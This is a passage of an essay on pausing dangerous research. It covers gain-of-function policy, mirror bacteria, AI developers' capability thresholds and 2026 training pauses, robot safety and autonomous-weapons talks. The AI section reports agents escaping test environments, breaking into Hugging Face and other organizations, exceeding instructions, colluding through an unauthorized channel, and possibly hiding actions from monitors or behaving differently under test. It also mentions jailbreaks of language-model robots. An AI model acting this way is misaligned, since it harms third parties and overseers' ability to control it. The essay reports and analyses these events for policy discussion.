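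The pause also gave people time to argue about the risk. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used much the same rate of past laboratory infections as Lipsitch and Galvani, but put the chance that an infection with an easily spread altered flu would go worldwide at between 5 and 60 percent. That gives a chance of a worldwide outbreak of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. Fouchier reached his figure of less than once in 33 billion years by cutting the risk much further to account for his own laboratory's equipment, vaccinated staff and quarantine plans. These precautions surely made an outbreak less likely than the general record implies, but he had little direct evidence for how much each one helped, and several could fail together if a worker didn't notice or report an accident.

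NIH commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits independently. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study in three parts. The analysts modeled accidents numerically, used both numbers and judgment for theft and attacks, and assessed the benefits separately. With no common unit for risks and benefits, they couldn't calculate whether the research was worth doing.

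Even the main accident results were ratios. Gryphon compared altered viruses with wild ones because researchers knew too little about how often laboratory workers make mistakes to calculate the absolute risk. To use invented figures, suppose an altered virus is ten times as likely as its wild relative to start a pandemic from a laboratory. The increase hardly matters if the wild virus would do so once in 10 million years, but if it would do so once in 1,000 years, the altered virus would start a pandemic about once a century. The ratio also depends on which wild virus analysts choose for comparison. An altered flu might look ordinary next to the strain that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 but alarming next to seasonal flu. Casagrande listed the use of the 1918 strain as a topic for discussion in February 2016.

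Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, complained that critics had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) therefore examined only the chapter on accidents, using mostly Gryphon's own numbers. The study partly supports Howard's complaint that risk-benefit analysts guess at their inputs, although Gryphon's staff thought researchers could collect much of the missing data.

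The ratios were still useful for deciding which experiments needed attention. After considering the study, NSABB recommended in May 2016 that the government give extra review only to the small share of gain-of-function studies that might produce a highly contagious and highly virulent pathogen. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted such a review in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause. By early 2023 the department had reviewed only three projects, and many critics thought the definition of studies needing extra review was too narrow. The COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin people still dispute, had made the question much more political.

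### From a pause to a ban

The government announced a broader policy in May 2024 but changed course before it took effect. The policy was due to start on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) cites possible widespread deaths, economic damage and insufficient oversight under the previous administration as reasons.

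NIH told institutions on June 18 to review all their projects by June 30 (Elliott, 2025). In July 2025, *Nature* reported that NIH had suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis, which already kills more than a million people a year. Officials finished the replacement policy more than ten months late, so researchers spent over a year under a suspension without knowing what the permanent rules would be.

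The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, finally set those rules. It forbids federal funding for work with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment, if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". An independent body must review any research that might meet this definition before an agency can fund it. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Purely computational research remains legal in most cases, even when scientists use it to design new organisms.

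Two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal under this policy, which contains no numerical threshold. One of its examples of a significant consequence, a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, might describe a bad flu season as well as a global catastrophe. Officials also define "potential" to exclude outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. This keeps the rule from covering most of microbiology, but reviewers might then dismiss a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating a pandemic virus. The policy also rejects dangerous research "in any circumstance", yet according to a footnote, officials should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm.

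In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director welcomed the policy as the first explicit prohibition on such research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safe facilities and training instead. Both sides appeal to pandemic prevention, so they disagree largely about whether the research prevents more pandemics than it might cause, and nobody has a good estimate of either number.

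The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their own instructions and the review body exists. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed flagged projects as paused in September 2026, and its deadline for guidance to institutions was November 17. Jones Day (2026) repeats the government's statement that stopping all such work in the United States would take new legislation. A company that takes no federal funds can therefore still do experiments that a university can't, unless another law forbids them.

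None of the pauses did much to fill the gap in the accident data, and the ban will not fill it either. A separate draft policy, described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), could help. It would replace the nearly 50-year-old recombinant DNA guidelines and cover all biological hazards, with fewer rules for low-risk work. Under the changes listed in NIH's table (2026), institutions would have a standard form for reporting accidents and would have to report every confirmed or potential laboratory infection. If they reported honestly and NIH also counted the hours people worked, researchers could begin to estimate how often infections happen.

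### Mirror bacteria

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, once worked toward building a mirror cell. In December 2024, she and 37 other scientists warned against it in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*. Several of the others had also seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence. The scientists changed their minds by reasoning from known biology, since nobody had made a mirror bacterium to test.

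They argued that living things recognize one another by molecular shape. An immune system has to recognize parts of a bacterium before it can attack, and a virus has to fit its host before it can infect it. Mirror molecules often don't fit, so the researchers expected a mirror bacterium to escape many of its natural enemies. It could use fewer kinds of nutrients than ordinary bacteria, so it might thrive only if it were robust enough. But nobody could recover it once it had spread through soil and oceans.

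In 2024, Adamala and colleagues asked both scientists and funders to hold back from creating mirror cells. They did not think that building weaknesses into the cells would make the work safe enough. The scientists at Asilomar had relied on weakened strains, but they were altering a familiar bacterium that natural defenses could already attack. A single failure with a mirror cell might be permanent. Adamala and colleagues wanted research to continue on mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and could be useful as drugs.

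One objection is that the danger remains a prediction. According to the Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life") on kz24.news, British government science advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. This is a good reason to doubt confident claims that mirror bacteria would destroy all life, but a weaker reason to build one, because a bacterium that grows unchecked in the blood could kill someone without entering their cells. Researchers can first study how immune systems react to mirror molecules, without making anything that reproduces.

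Another objection is that a restriction now would be premature. The 2024 paper estimated that the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years. Rules written this early might also restrict work on useful molecules, because some of the components needed for a mirror cell could also help scientists manufacture drugs. The synthetic biologist John Glass said that nearly everyone considers creating mirror life a very bad idea, but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. People who agree that no one should create a mirror organism can still disagree about where research toward it should stop.

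Scientists at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 urged that nobody create mirror life. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic, and specialists discussed regulation at a conference in Singapore that September, according to kz24.news. Under the US policy of July 2026, creating mirror organisms counts as making a biological agent more harmful, so federal agencies may not fund it. None of these measures is a binding worldwide ban.

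Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarizes a 2026 RAND strategy that goes further and aims to stop anyone, anywhere, from making the first mirror organism. RAND reasons that there may be few early warning signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, so governments can't rely on adjusting the rules as they learn. It wants the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, because secrecy would be impractical and could start a race. It also expects that some people may try to make a mirror organism anyway, because they don't believe the warnings or think they could control the result as a weapon. Openness may draw such people's attention to the idea, but the *Science* article has already made it public.

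### Why agreement came more easily

We would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, at least for now, and that makes a ban easier to agree on. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ban halves the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster. If the research would have been worth $100 million a year, the break-even formula makes the ban worthwhile when the chance without it is above 1 in 50,000. If the research would have been worth $5 billion a year, the chance has to be above 1 in 1,000. People with very different estimates could easily all be above the lower threshold but disagree about whether the chance exceeds the higher one. Mirror bacteria roughly fit the first case, and gain-of-function research, which might help prevent a pandemic, roughly fits the second.

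It also helped that mirror bacteria did not exist, so no patients depended on them and no company had to withdraw a product. Few groups had the skills to work toward making them, so the people who would have had to stop could discuss it among themselves, and some of them gave the warning. By contrast, many virologists in 2014 had grants and careers that depended on gain-of-function work. Recombinant DNA promised far more than mirror bacteria do, but scientists could accept Asilomar's rules because most of their experiments would soon continue.

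Developers of other technologies could likewise agree not to build a particular dangerous system while keeping its useful components, which would probably be easier before anyone starts selling it. They could also start with strict rules and run tests that might justify relaxing them, as NIH did with recombinant DNA. A pause needs this kind of research too, since the gain-of-function pause ended with the accident rates still unknown. It also helps if the people who would profit from the work support the restriction, though that can't be arranged in every field.

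Other parts depend on biology. Scientists could study bacteria in a sealed room, and they could weaken a strain so that it died outside. AI developers have borrowed the idea of four biosafety levels for their own safety standards, but a company usually earns money from an AI model by letting the public use it, and thieves can copy the model without physically removing anything. Armies buy drones to use outdoors. Mirror bacteria would also threaten whoever released them, which gives rival countries a shared reason to hold back, whereas a country with better drones or more capable AI might expect to gain an advantage over rivals.

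## AI and robotics: capability thresholds, pauses and weapons talks

AI developers have no record of catastrophes to learn from, so the leading ones use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have followed and says that these policies influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

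### Safety levels borrowed from biology

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the four laboratory biosafety levels. In the first version, ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later.

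Like the rules that followed Asilomar, the levels set stricter precautions for more worrying hazards without requiring agreement on a probability. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to the model Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them, because its testers could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic preferred to add protections that might prove unnecessary. The protections include software that blocks dangerous requests, checks on who may bypass that software, and defenses against theft of the model's weights.

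The comparison with biology is weaker for measuring hazards, because a model's abilities depend on what people add to it. A microbiologist can infect animals with a virus in a sealed laboratory and learn roughly how dangerous that strain is, and a frozen sample will be much the same next year. With the same weights, a model may fail at a task when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can reason step by step, use the internet or make many attempts. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes to the policy that some of its early tests left out such basic techniques, although it thought the risk of having badly underestimated a model was low. Further training can also add abilities, and a model may detect a test and behave differently. Unlike a virus, a model can also look for a way out of the place where it is tested, and the worst AI incident of 2026 began inside a test environment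 that was meant to be isolated.

Anthropic has given up part of the analogy. Since October 2024, "ASL" has referred to sets of safeguards and no longer to models. Since February 2026, its policy has not listed the controls that more capable models will need, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, which is close to a safety case. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes these four thresholds.

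| What the AI system can do | What Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them |
| Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the threat |
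| Sabotage important work that people trust it with, such as training its successor | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them |
| Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Keep and analyze records of all critical development work, research stronger security and publish reports for outside review |

The last threshold shows how hard such rules are to write, and Anthropic acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 each year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81. But nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Anthropic decided in July that a model would not cross the threshold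 if its help only kept overall progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

### The dropped pledge

Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It still promises to delay highly capable models (those at the last threshold in the table) in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. It says it may also pause in other situations but doesn't promise to.

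Its main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

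The existence of competitors does not by itself support this argument, because a pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from other models by more than it removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's next model would add 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and a rival's would add 2. If Anthropic pauses, the total falls from 3 points to 2, unless the pause also makes the rival's model riskier, for example because Anthropic's research would have made it safer. That increase would have to exceed 1 point for the pause to do net harm. Anthropic may be right that pausing has effects like this, but nobody has measured them, and a company that earns money by continuing has an obvious reason to believe in them.

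Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty, because staff had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so might force the company to stop. Williams and Freund add that the pledge had always been weaker than it looked, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. They disliked the rewrite at first, but came to think it was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow.

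They still objected that breaking the old pledge would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators, while keeping it would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to lose money. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. Companies that had copied the policy might now weaken their own. Anthropic also sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports, with outside review in only some cases. They also wrote that if no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for laws that would make everyone stop.

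Williams and Freund also noticed that the rewrite removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations without explanation. They guessed that Anthropic no longer thought these were likely to cause a catastrophe. Less than five months later, AI agents carried out a serious cyberattack on their own.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Some of the tasks were impossible by design. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently expecting to find answers there, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* ("OpenAI paused training of powerful models for two weeks for safety reasons"). They accessed a limited set of data and several accounts. METR, an independent organization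 that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 had joined the break-in, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist proposes a limit until AI is safer").

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts an incident as a loss of control only if control is extremely costly or impossible to regain. This incident did not qualify, because OpenAI contained the agents. But in earlier laboratory experiments, researchers had given models artificial opportunities to misbehave, whereas these agents attacked a real company without being told to. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and that the company noticed only after the attack. That delay is worrying for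 any plan that relies on noticing trouble early.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned run was still on hold when Profile.ru reported the news. Smaller runs continued so that staff could test new protections. OpenAI isolated its research systems more thoroughly from the internet and monitored its most capable models more closely. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models themselves.

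Anthropic had also found that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests. It stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2026), called the companies' temporary slowdowns a good first step. He wanted pauses that outsiders could predict and verify, and he thought serious preventive controls still seemed missing.

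On September 1, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. Under the policy's 2025 version, a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI still began releasing the model within days, but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. At the end of the month, the company shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse in safety tests. A capability threshold might not have caught this problem, because a model can become less likely to stay within its instructions without becoming more capable.

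OpenAI paused training again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI later gave a different reason, saying that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed training on October 1 after 11 days. The pause must therefore have begun around September 20, about five days before the public heard of it.

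During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from restricted environments, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training without internet access. The company said the agents had found no route to the internet that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. The pause was worthwhile because people learned something they could act on. By contrast, the US pause on gain-of-function research lasted about three years and left the accident rates unknown. However, OpenAI learned much less about why its agents looked for weaknesses than about the weaknesses themselves.

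Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs worked. Two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organizations had not checked the fixes. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

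In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth before safety. He used "loss of control" much more broadly than AI safety researchers do. The same article describes OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to check, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that the agreements don't give them the same access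 as employees, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### Proposals to slow down

OpenAI released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. A week later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) ("New AIs are already too powerful to release") summarized interviews in which OpenAI and Anthropic employees said that some unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. Neither company had announced a general halt.

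Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on November 22 that developers agree on a limit to their models' abilities until they can monitor the models better. One measure he suggested was perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thought new abilities might appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he didn't know what they would be.

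Perplexity would give a common scale only for AI models, and even that scale is hard to build. Each company measures perplexity on different text, so their figures aren't comparable, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its figure. Pachocki therefore wanted to combine several measures. A low perplexity doesn't show that a model is dangerous, so to turn the ceiling into a limit on risk, somebody would have to estimate what models at that level might do.

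On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well the model follows its developers' intentions), and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

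The delay is some evidence against the strongest version of the argument for dropping the pledge, since Anthropic found that it could stop for six weeks while its rivals continued. Six weeks is short, though a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* calls it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei still considered halting AI altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

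UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continued during the delay and that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security. Amodei also asked Congress for a law with five parts: risk assessments before both training and release; compulsory tests, with a power to ban dangerous releases; evaluators inside the companies; limits on AI systems that improve their successors; and a slower pace for the most powerful models. To slow the pace, he preferred banning companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability without adequate safeguards. This is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, except that the law would also bind its competitors.

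Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. They wanted a flexible limit on how far AI may surpass people, and developers could raise that limit in steps as they showed they could handle each step's risks. UA.News points out that they didn't explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. By early December neither proposal was law, and Anthropic's delay was still under way.

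Critics doubted both Anthropic's motives and its proposals. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused the company in 2025 of using fear to get rules that suited it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complained that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or could check the new one. But Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing about a delay of more than a month. That is a reason to believe in the delay, since a false statement in the filing could have legal consequences. The company's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, though index funds were also buying them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that even the best practices Anthropic hopes to spread are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

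### What is known about dangerous robots

Investigators can count the people hurt by ordinary robots. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. Most involved a robot fixed in place that struck a worker, often during maintenance.

Engineers have used this kind of experience to write standards. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, includes rules on barriers, emergency stops and speed limits near people. A related document from 2016 sets limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body, based partly on tests of when volunteers began to feel pain. For important safety controls, engineers have usually aimed for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous use. They can calculate the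 failure rate because they know how often switches and sensors fail.

These standards don't help much with the catastrophic cases, because they are meant for owners who don't want the robot to hurt anyone. The evidence for those cases is uneven. Most of the technology needed for attacks with large numbers of autonomous weapons already exists. Ukraine's government said the country made more than two million drones in 2024, though people piloted most of them. The same year, a single computer directed more than 10,000 drones in a light show in Shenzhen, along planned paths and with nobody trying to jam them. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a link to an operator, but they didn't establish whether any drone had chosen and killed a person by itself. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public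 information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack. No one has shown all these abilities together in one large attack, but such an attack would require combining and improving known technologies, not a scientific discovery.

Joy's self-copying robots are much further away. In 2005 researchers at Cornell University built a small robot from four cubes that could assemble a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes, but only if people supplied finished cubes. The RepRap project's 3D printers can print many of their own plastic parts, but people have to provide the motors and electronics and assemble the printers. In 2021 biologists reported clumps of frog cells that gathered loose cells into new clumps, a process that died out after a few rounds. None of these machines could mine metal, make chips or find its own supplies. A factory full of robots could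 make more robots, but it would depend on supplies that people could cut off.

Researchers have tested parts of the third danger, in which an AI system that nobody controls directs robots. In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania wrote prompts that made robots with language models accept harmful commands, such as driving into pedestrians in a simulation. In 2025 security researchers described a flaw that would let an attacker take over some commercial walking robots and spread the attack from one to another nearby. The Hugging Face incident showed that AI agents can break into a real company's computers without anyone asking them to. No known AI system has taken over a fleet of machines this way, and most of the world's four million or more industrial robots are fixed in place. The danger will grow if companies put AI agents in charge of mobile robots and vehicles,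 so restricting what an agent may connect to is a precaution against the risks of both AI and robotics.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

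From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts tried to settle the contents of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons without deciding whether it would be binding. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes delegates arguing over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed a passage in the draft saying that people can't transfer responsibility to machines. The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a UN transcript.

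The next step was the treaty's review conference in November. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text. In October, 163 states supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough. But the conference ended on November 21 without a mandate for a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will have two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

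About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiating a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Israel opposed this approach, as did the United States and Russia, which argue that existing law is enough. Diplomats told InfoCom, a Greek news site, that some formal sessions had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. China takes a position between the two camps. It has said it would support a ban, but in a 2022 paper it defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that a ban might cover few weapons that any army wants. One requirement was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started.

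### Why the talks are about control

The delegates have mostly discussed who controls autonomous weapons and who is responsible for what they do, rather than how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. One reason is that the delegates are trying to extend the laws of war, which require people to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. A commander can't do this without knowing roughly what a weapon will hit, where and when. The person who switches on an autonomous weapon may know none of these things. If the weapon then attacks a school bus, a court can't punish it, and the commander may say that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

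This problem arises even if the weapon kills only one person, so the case for a ban doesn't depend on whether a drone swarm could kill a million people or how likely such an attack is. The negotiators of the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a cruel weapon before armies had widely used it, without first estimating how many people it would blind. This approach is practical for governments that can't agree on probabilities.

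A rule requiring human control may limit the size of an attack only by accident. If a person had to spend one minute approving each strike, an army that wanted to hit 10,000 targets in an hour would need about 167 people working without a break. If a commander could instead approve a whole area and a type of target, it would need one person. Both arrangements could count as human control, depending on what "context-appropriate" means, but only the first would make a sudden attack by a small group much harder. Human approval also doesn't prevent a deliberate massacre, since a person can approve one.

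### Who can stop, and at what cost

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and each company's managers can stop its training, as OpenAI's did twice in three months. Getting the other companies to stop as well is harder. Fudan University summarizes a proposal for leading laboratories in several countries to pause together, provided each can verify what the others are doing. By contrast, many states and armed groups can buy or build drones, so even an agreement among all 128 parties to the weapons convention would leave out some of the likely users.

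Inspections are also easier to imagine for AI developers than for armies with autonomous drones. Training a leading model requires a large data center, and evaluators who work inside a company can see its records, though so far only those the company has agreed to show them. Nobody has tested such inspections between rival countries. An inspector can count drones but can't tell by looking at them whether they need a pilot. An army could show inspectors drone software that requires a person to approve every strike, then change it after they leave. It could keep records showing that a person approved each attack, but it is unlikely to give them to an enemy during a war.

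An AI company that pauses risks losing customers and its lead over rivals. OpenAI's two pauses, one of two weeks and one of 11 days, add up to about 7 percent of a year, so constant monitoring that uses 20 percent more computing power may well cost it more in the long run. When a company pauses, people outside it wait longer for any benefits, but they also bear most of the danger if it continues, as Hugging Face discovered. A country that gives up a weapon may be defeated. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty against landmines because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. But a country that fears an enemy may still accept limits. Ukraine relies heavily on drones to defend itself, yet it was among the states that supported or were open to binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.
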